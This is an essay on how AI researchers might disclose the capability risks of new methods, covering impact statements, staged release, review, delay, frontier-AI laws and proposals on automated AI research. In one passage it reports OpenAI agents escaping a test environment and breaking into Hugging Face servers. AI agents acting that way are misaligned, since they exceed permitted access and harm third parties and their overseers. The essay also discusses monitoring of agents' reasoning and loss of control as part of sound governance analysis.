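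*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) offers a form, the "X-Risk Sheet", that researchers can fill in. An existential risk, or x-risk, is one that threatens human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The sheet is for papers on AI safety, so its first part covers how the work would reduce such risks. Researchers describe a future in which their work could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life, for example, and tick a box if their findings rest on strong theoretical assumptions.

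The second part covers the balance between safety and general capability. Authors explain how their work improves safety more than capability, then describe a way it could nonetheless hasten general capabilities or the onset of existential risk. They also tick a box for each of these statements that applies: the work advances tasks that are already part of ordinary capability research; it helps with general goals such as efficiency, reasoning, planning or recursive self-improvement; it involves skills that correlate with general cognitive ability in people; and its safety gains come from making AI more capable.

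A paper like HRM-Text would have little to say in the first part, because it does not aim to reduce existential risk. The second part suits it well. It would tick the box for general goals, since it claims greater efficiency, and the instruction to argue against itself would lead the team to write down the worry they might otherwise mention only to each other.

But a tick doesn't show how large an effect is, since a team would tick the same box for saving 3 percent of compute as for saving 99 percent. Nanayakkara and colleagues found efficiency mentioned in 30 percent of the statements they read, so a large share of the teams at a conference might tick that box, which wouldn't help readers find the few papers that matter. Hendrycks and Mazeika's group has attached completed sheets to some of its own later papers, but NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR don't require them.

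### Ritual, speculation and burden

Required statements tend to become boilerplate. In 2020 the NeurIPS organizers offered theorists a sentence saying that their work had no foreseeable consequence for society, and many copied it. Ashurst and colleagues also found authors who stuck closely to the four bullet points in the template. Conferences could make copying harder by asking for details that differ from paper to paper, such as the cost of reproducing the result or the experiment that would change the authors' minds. Asking for probabilities would prevent copying less reliably, because if most teams learn that "1 percent" satisfies reviewers, that number will become the new boilerplate.

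Others doubt that machine learning researchers have anything useful to say about society. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite the worry that such statements will be closer to "speculative fiction". The five researchers know no more than anyone else about how rival governments would react to their method, but they know more than almost anyone about how it might scale, who could copy it, and which parts of its reasoning people can read. A good statement can stick to these topics and leave the rest to other experts. Authors also speculate freely about benefits. NeurIPS lets them mention goals they have not reached, as long as they make that clear, and the same standard would work for dangers.

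Saving time is another reason to base the rule on the size of a paper's claim. Authors submitted more than 9,400 papers to NeurIPS in 2020. If each risk statement took two hours to write, statements for all of them would take about 18,800 hours, or more than nine years of full-time work for one person. Requiring statements only for the 2 percent with the largest claims would reduce the total to about 376 hours.

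The burden would be heavier for some researchers than for others. In 2020, papers whose authors all worked in the United States averaged 182 words on impact, compared with 135 for papers whose authors all worked in China. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that writing in English may be part of the reason. A small team also can't assign people to the subject, as OpenAI did for GPT-3. But the five researchers already have to describe their work's limitations and how much computing they used for the NeurIPS checklist, so they have about half of a risk statement.

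Authors may worry more that a hostile reviewer will use a disclosed risk against them. NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward authors, not punish them, for being open about limitations and possible harm. But reviewers may not follow this advice, and an author with one chance at publication may not want to risk it.

### A worked example

Here is an illustrative statement of about 200 words for a paper like HRM-Text. Sapient did not write it. The test result and training cost come from HRM-Text, but the probabilities, threshold and withheld ideas are invented.

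> *Illustration.* With equal training compute, our model scored 4 points higher than a conventional model on a test of general knowledge. We trained each model once and have not tried versions above 1 billion parameters. Larger models wrote part of our training data, and we have not shown that our method can surpass them. If the advantage grows with scale, developers could build more capable systems sooner, with less time to make them safe. We guess there is a 2 percent chance that our method will cut the compute needed for leading models at least tenfold within five years. We would raise this to 10 percent if, at 10 billion parameters, a conventional model needed three times as much compute to match ours. Otherwise we would lower it below 1 percent. Part of the model's reasoning takes place in internal numbers that people cannot read, and we have not tested whether existing monitoring tools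 work on it. Reproducing our model costs about $1,500. We are releasing the code, data and weights. We are withholding our untested ideas for larger versions, because they might speed up development and nobody needs them to check our results.

The statement starts with evidence, as the checklist against hype recommends. It gives the 4-point gap rather than the reduction in compute, which is more flattering but did not come from the architecture alone. The sentence about larger models keeps readers from crediting the method with all of that reduction.

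The second paragraph names one route to greater capability. It leaves out the many ways people could misuse a language model, because listing them would make the paragraph longer without informing readers about this method.

The team assigns its 2 percent probability to an event that people can later check, a tenfold saving for leading models within five years. A claim like "Our method may matter" could never turn out to be wrong. The team calls the 2 percent a "guess" because no experiment produced it, and a reader who prefers another number can substitute it without rejecting the rest.

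The three probabilities have to fit together. If q is the chance that the larger experiment reaches the threshold, and r is the team's estimate if it does not, then

0.02 = 0.10 × q + r × (1 − q).

With q = 0.15, r is about 0.006, which agrees with "below 1 percent". If the team privately thought the experiment had an even chance of succeeding, its present estimate would have to be at least 5 percent, so 2 percent would be too low. This calculation takes a few minutes and can show a team that it is more worried, or less worried, than it thought.

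The team admits what it has not tested about oversight. It writes "part of" because some of the reasoning remains readable. The researchers could try one monitoring tool on their small model if they had a spare week, and reporting the result would improve the statement more than any rewording.

Readers can judge who could build on the work from what it would cost to reproduce. Hobbyists could do it for $1,500, but only a few companies could if it cost $50 million. The figure covers only the final training run, not the failed attempts before it. NeurIPS wants authors to disclose whether the whole project used more compute than the paper reports, but someone who follows a published recipe doesn't have to repeat the failures.

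The last sentence is the hardest to justify, because competitors may become curious when the team admits that it has ideas for larger versions. But if the team said nothing, readers would assume that they had seen everything, and a safety researcher would not know that there was more to ask about. The team says what kind of information it is withholding and why, without describing the ideas. Withholding them is also compatible with the rules on reproducibility, because NeurIPS expects authors to provide a way to verify their main results, and these ideas played no part in those results. The team would have needed a much better reason to withhold a step of the training method.

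Financial interests are missing because they belong elsewhere in the paper. NeurIPS collects them in a separate disclosure with the final version. Reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote a paper, and they could work it out from a sentence about shares in a particular company.

At ICML the statement would replace the stock text, and at ICLR it would fit easily within the one-page limit. At NeurIPS it would take up part of the nine pages, and the authors would answer "yes" to the tenth question and say where the statement is. They should also include it in any version they post online before review, because other groups may have been using the method for months by the time a conference publishes the paper.

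## Who should be told, when, and what the law requires

The five researchers can publish a withheld finding later, but they can't take back a paper once they post it online, where competitors, safety researchers and officials can all read it at once. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues argue in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that this difference should count when nobody knows how dangerous a finding is. It gives the team a reason to consider slower or narrower ways of publishing, although most of these work better for a finished model than for a method.

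### Staged release

The best-known staged release is GPT-2's. In February 2019 OpenAI described the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a 124-million-parameter version. It released a 355-million version in May, a 774-million version in August and the full model in November. Between releases it watched for misuse and gave university researchers early access to the larger versions.

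In August, before OpenAI released its full-size model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released their own model of the same size, which they thought anyone could reproduce for about $50,000 in computing. OpenAI's nine-month schedule therefore delayed public access to a model of this size by about six months. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also trained a copy, but decided not to release it after talking to OpenAI and others.

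The company used the time to take measurements. In November Irene Solaiman and colleagues at OpenAI reported that they had found no strong evidence of misuse. Readers in a Cornell study rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version, so releasing the full model added little to the danger of convincing fake text. OpenAI had also built a detector that recognized about 95 percent of the full model's output. None of this shows that the staged release prevented any harm, since perhaps nobody would have misused the full model if OpenAI had released it in February.

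Staged release works less well for a method than for a trained model. Outsiders needed money and some skill to train their own GPT-2, but a good laboratory could reimplement the five researchers' method within weeks of reading the paper. The harm from a learning method would also come later. People can misuse a text generator as soon as they have it, but somebody would have to scale up the method first, which might take years. The team would therefore learn almost nothing from publishing half of its work and seeing no harm for six months.

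A better plan would tie each step to an event that changes the risk. The team could publish its scores and a general description now, and the full design once someone has tried existing monitoring tools on the small model. Until then, nobody could check the scores, and competitors would already know that a small model of roughly this kind can solve hard puzzles.

### Review before publication

Wasil and colleagues studied how biologists, computer security researchers and nuclear scientists handle dangerous findings, and made three recommendations for AI companies. Researchers would fill in a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publishing a paper or sharing a model. A Catastrophic Risk Review Board, with members from the company's safety and security teams, would review these decisions. They also recommend that the company store findings in private, time-stamped repositories, an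 arrangement they call "responsive access".

The time stamp matters because researchers publish partly to get credit for being first. A team can create one without trusting anyone by publicly posting a cryptographic hash of its manuscript. The hash is a short string of characters that changes completely if a single word of the manuscript changes, and nobody can work out the manuscript from it. If the team later releases the manuscript, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text existed when the hash was posted.

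The five researchers could seal their estimate of the danger in the same way. They could record today that they give their method a 2 percent chance of mattering, and why, then reveal the record in five years, whatever has happened by then. Enough such records would show how well teams judge their own methods, without drawing attention to a particular method in the meantime. But nobody could learn of the danger from a sealed record, and another group could still publish the method and get most of the credit.

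Review boards have weaknesses too. Their members work for the company whose papers they judge, and a board that can only advise will lose arguments with managers who want to publish. A board can also overlook risks that don't involve malicious use. Wasil and colleagues suggest that DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, on the best use of training compute, may have increased the number of groups able to build powerful language models. A board that asked only about malicious users would probably have approved that paper, for the same reason that general methods pass under the conference rules. The board would also need to ask whether the work helps others build more capable systems sooner.

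Researchers broadly support review in principle. Baobao Zhang and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and a majority thought that machine learning institutions should review some work for possible harm before publication. In spring 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford, asked 92 experts what laboratories trying to build AGI should do. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports that 98 percent of the 51 who replied agreed with internal review before publication.

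The second result is less impressive than it looks, because Schuett and colleagues chose respondents for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, and these people liked nearly everything on the list. On average, 85 percent agreed with each of the 50 practices, and only one practice failed to win a majority. Neither survey made respondents weigh review against what they would have to give up for it, such as three months of a doctoral student's time. Both also concerned institutions. A team of five has no safety department, so review would mean asking two or three outsiders, including at least one who is likely to object, to read the draft in confidence.

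### Delay

A team can also finish its paper and wait to publish it. MIRI's policy of keeping research private by default is an extreme version of this, and large companies have moved in the same direction. In an interview cited by Wasil and colleagues, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested AI's culture of open publication might have to end. He compared some people in the field to experimenters who don't realize they are "holding dangerous material".

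In April 2025 the Financial Times, drawing on current and former employees, reported that DeepMind had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and required more people to approve them. The employees gave mostly commercial reasons, saying DeepMind did not want to help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. One described a blocked paper about weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT. A person close to DeepMind said it did not block papers on security flaws and only gave other companies time to fix the flaws before publication.

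A company might embargo a paper for six months to protect its lead over rivals or because it fears its technology is dangerous, so outsiders can't infer the motive from the length of the delay. The company's conduct during the delay is better evidence. A company motivated by safety would probably show the paper to outside safety researchers early and withhold dangerous results even when they make its products look good. A company protecting its lead has no reason to do either. The newspaper reported little sign of these steps, which makes the commercial explanation more likely, although the company could be taking them without reporters hearing of it.

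Delay also fails if someone else finds the method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that another group has a 5 percent chance of publishing it each month. The chance that nobody does so within six months is 0.95^6, or about 74 percent, and the team delays the method by about 5.3 months on average. If the monthly chance is 20 percent, these figures fall to 26 percent and 3.7 months. Several months could be worth having if safety researchers know about the method and are working on it, but if nobody knows, the world will be no better prepared when the delay ends.

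### Private notice

The team could tell a few people before everyone else. This works for software flaws because the program's maker can fix them. A general learning method has no maker who can fix it, so the team first has to work out who could do something useful with the information.

Other developers are the least promising group to tell. Telling other laboratories had the lowest average support of all 50 practices in Schuett and colleagues' survey, at 0.4 on a scale from −2 to 2. Of the respondents, 13 percent disagreed, 29 percent were neutral and 16 percent didn't know, which leaves about 42 percent in favor. Schuett and colleagues don't explain why, but an obvious objection for an unproven method is that a private warning gives a rich competitor information that its own competitors don't have. Telling another developer makes more sense when it is already training a large version of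 the method and the sender has found something wrong with it.

Outside evaluators such as METR are better placed. The five researchers could send an evaluator their model and one specific question, such as whether existing monitoring tools detect when the model is reasoning toward a forbidden answer. But an evaluator with a few dozen staff can answer only a few such requests, and will probably prefer those from companies whose models millions of people use. At a large company, the people who know most about a risk may also need permission to talk to anyone outside.

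A dispute at OpenAI shows what can happen when the limits of that permission are unclear. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, the website where Sapient published HRM-Text. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and around the start of October it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

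The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* reproduces posts by Korbak, who had been METR's main technical contact. He wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave for firing him was the way he communicated with METR, and that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three said that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

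OpenAI gives a different account. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company wrote on X that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company also said it remained committed to outside evaluators and agreed with the letter's recommendations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which OpenAI says the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm.

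Outsiders can't tell whether the researchers broke OpenAI's rules, because OpenAI has not described the violation and the researchers say they don't know what it was. Mowshowitz reports that most people outside the company who commented believe the researchers, but this is weak evidence, since the commenters have seen no more documents than anyone else. Either way, talking to an evaluator was risky even for people whose job included it. They either broke the company's rules or followed them and were not protected. A company that wants evaluators to hear about risks should write down in advance what its staff may send them and who decides in doubtful cases.

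The remaining option is to tell a government. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that created a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the US government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. That process is for finished models from leading companies, so it does not fit a puzzle solver with an interesting design. The five researchers could still write to a government AI institute, but no official would have a duty to read the letter, and a government that took it seriously might fund the method in response.

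### Duties under American law

A team that wants to do only what the law requires should start with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. It took effect on January 1, 2026, with some provisions following a year later, according to the National Law Review. The law applies to a "frontier developer", someone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

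Every frontier developer must publish basic information about each new model when releasing it. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments for each new model. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

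SB 53 also covers unreleased models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. Officials keep these summaries confidential. Lawmakers chose this deliberately, since an earlier draft would have made such assessments public, according to the Legislature's analysis of the bill. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

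Two smaller provisions bear on honest disclosure. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless it spoke reasonably and in good faith. As written, this covers invented dangers as well as false reassurance. A developer that removes secrets from a published document must also describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the original for five years. The sample statement for a paper like HRM-Text included a voluntary description of this kind when it mentioned untested ideas for larger versions.

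The law protects employees who report danger only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They may then tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or certain colleagues. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company.

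The list of recipients does not include METR, other private evaluators or journalists. SB 53 therefore protects an employee for telling the attorney general about a dangerous model, but not for telling METR. Lawmakers removed the protection for contractors and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause names only large frontier developers.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the final version closely tracks SB 53 in many respects. The law firm Davis Polk lists the main duties as filing disclosures, publishing risk management documents and reporting safety incidents, with the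 heaviest duties for large developers. The state's Department of Financial Services can write and enforce further rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains, so some details may still change.

Federal action could also weaken or override both laws. In December 2025 President Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). California has nevertheless kept adding rules. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that set standards for third-party audits of AI systems, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026).

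### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to fine these providers a year later. Providers must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those who release a model under a free and open-source license can skip the first two, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

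The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter write a risk framework and give the EU's AI Office a report on each model, covering dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it.

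The Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests under real-world conditions. The five researchers can therefore train and study their network without telling the EU anything. A company that offers its model to everyone, as Sapient did with HRM-Text, would find it harder to argue that research was its only purpose, but the question hardly matters for a model this small.

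### What the thresholds miss

HRM-Text took about 10²¹ operations to train, assuming its 736 processor-hours (about 2.65 million seconds) ran at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a realistic rate for one modern processor. The table compares this figure with the legal thresholds. One comes from the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which generally treat a model that generates text as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10²³ operations. The last column shows what a training run at each threshold would cost if the price rose from HRM-Text's $1,500 in proportion to the number of operations.

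| Legal category | Training compute | Multiple of HRM-Text | Cost at the same price |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model (EU guidelines) | 10²³ | 100 | $150,000 |
| Presumed systemic risk (EU) | 10²⁵ | 10,000 | $15 million |
| Frontier model (California) | 10²⁶ | 100,000 | $150 million |

Sapient could have used a hundred times as much compute on the same model and still only just reached the lowest of these thresholds. The thresholds don't adjust for how efficient a method is. If a new method cut the compute needed for a given ability a thousandfold, a model that would have needed 10²⁶ operations would need 10²³, and its developer would have no duties under SB 53 and only the lightest ones in Europe. The thresholds therefore work worst for the kind of discovery that worries the five researchers.

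Ordinary progress has the same effect more slowly. Anson Ho guesses that better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given ability tenfold a year, which would mean a thousandfold cut in three years. Both jurisdictions have anticipated this to some extent. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and the Commission can change the European threshold without a new law.

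Another gap concerns the compute used to generate training data. Larger models generated part of HRM-Text's training data, but SB 53's definition counts compute from the original training run and later modifications without mentioning the compute that produced the data. The preamble to the EU's Act includes synthetic data generation, but doesn't specify how to treat data that another company generated and gave away, as Nvidia did with one of Sapient's sources.

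More fundamentally, all these laws regulate models. The definition of risk in SB 53 covers only catastrophes to which a developer's own frontier model might contribute. Even a very large company could publish a method that lets many other groups build dangerous systems and have nothing to report under that definition, unless the method also raised the risk from one of its own models.

There is still a good case for leaving small research alone. A duty that began at 10²¹ operations would apply to anyone who spends $1,500 on computing, including students, hobbyists and thousands of academic teams whose methods will come to nothing. Most would submit boilerplate, as authors did when NeurIPS required impact statements, and officials would have to search it for the few important reports. Some researchers would stop publishing or move elsewhere. California's lawmakers gave a similar reason in SB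 53, writing that they want to alert the public to the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

The law may also apply later to a method that needs little compute. If the method really works, a large company will probably use it in a large training run, and that run will cross a threshold regardless of who invented the method. This argument is strong as long as dangerous ability still takes a great deal of compute. It fails if the method is so efficient that a small group can build something dangerous below every threshold, and by then a paper published years earlier would have shown everyone how. Legislators acknowledged this possibility in another of SB 53's findings, which says that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

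A government could close some of the gap without regulating small teams. It could name an office to accept voluntary, confidential reports about methods, promise that reporting creates no new duties, and pay a few experts to run the scaling experiments that small teams can't afford. Researchers could then report a concern and learn whether it was justified. However, spies would have a strong reason to target an office that held a list of the most promising untested methods, and the government itself might be tempted to use the list.

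### Proposals to govern automated research

Two proposals from September 2026 would regulate how AI research is done, as well as finished products. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) considers what governments should do if AI systems take over most of the work of improving AI. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

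By an intelligence explosion they mean AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Whether recursive self-improvement would speed up in this way depends on a quantity r, the returns to research effort. In the simplest model, where twice the effort makes research go twice as fast and AI does all the work, each doubling in the quality of the software takes

2^(1/r − 1)

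times as long as the one before. With r = 0.8, each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the last and progress fades. With r = 1.2 it takes 11 percent less time, and with r = 1.9 it takes 28 percent less, so progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, they calculate, AI would be advancing ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

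They acknowledge how uncertain this is. The estimates of r rest on limited data. Nobody knows whether experiments must grow along with the largest models, and if they must, a shortage of computing power could prevent the explosion. Training runs that last months could also slow it down. As evidence on the other side, they cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March.

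Chan and colleagues first recommend that governments consider requiring companies to report standard measures of automation, such as the share of research contributions that AI produces, how fast efficiency improves, and how they divide spending between people and computing. Existing rules, including SB 53 and the EU's code, either don't cover internal research use adequately or don't specify what to measure. Chan and colleagues also suggest that independent auditors might evaluate systems before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies permanently.

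Other recommendations would affect the research more directly. Governments could limit how much capabilities increase in a given period, require some automated research systems to run on isolated networks, and prepare to pause particular research workloads in data centers. They could also steer research toward safety and useful applications through tax incentives, prizes or grants of computing time.

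Chan and colleagues themselves warn that a government could use badly designed powers to slow down every company except a favorite. The involvement of people from leading companies raises a related worry, since those companies could afford auditors and reporting staff more easily than new rivals could. But the strictest requirements would fall mainly on companies at the frontier of automated research, including the coauthors' employers, which weakens this concern. The proposal also leaves a gap for unproven methods. It would base duties on how well a company's AI can do research, which is a better trigger than training compute, but the five researchers' puzzle solver can't do research at all. Regulators would therefore notice the method only after a large company had adopted it and the efficiency figures began to change.

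The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on September 23, 2026, would go much further. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would permanently ban such systems and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

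The bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that a precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits.

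Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. The sponsors' press release supports the objection, since it says that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" (reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*). Supporters of a pause may see outlawing existing AI as the bill's purpose, but then the bill is much more than a ban on a future technology. Reason also points out that the bill uses "recursive self-improvement" only once, without defining it, and that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

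Other critics worry about China. In RedState's *Sanders’ Gift to Beijing* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation predicts that China would be unlikely to stop if the United States did. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI companies, calls a permanent ban by one country "too broad", though he finds parts of the bill defensible. The sponsors reply that the bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety staff, but it is unlikely to pass Congress.

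For a small team, the most troubling feature of the precursor rule is that it could penalize honest disclosure. Recklessness generally means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. Suppose a court read "could lead to" broadly enough to cover an early-stage method. A paper that gave the method a 2 percent chance of contributing to dangerous general intelligence would then be written evidence that the team knew of the risk and carried on. A team that published the same method without mentioning the risk would be harder to prosecute. A law of this kind would need to explicitly protect people who report risks in good faith, or it would discourage researchers from writing them down.

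Casar has since suggested starting with a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, and thinks some Republicans might support it. A ban limited to AI that designs better AI would leave the five researchers' puzzle solver legal. It might cover a cheaper way of training AI that designs AI, but that would depend on a definition nobody has written yet.
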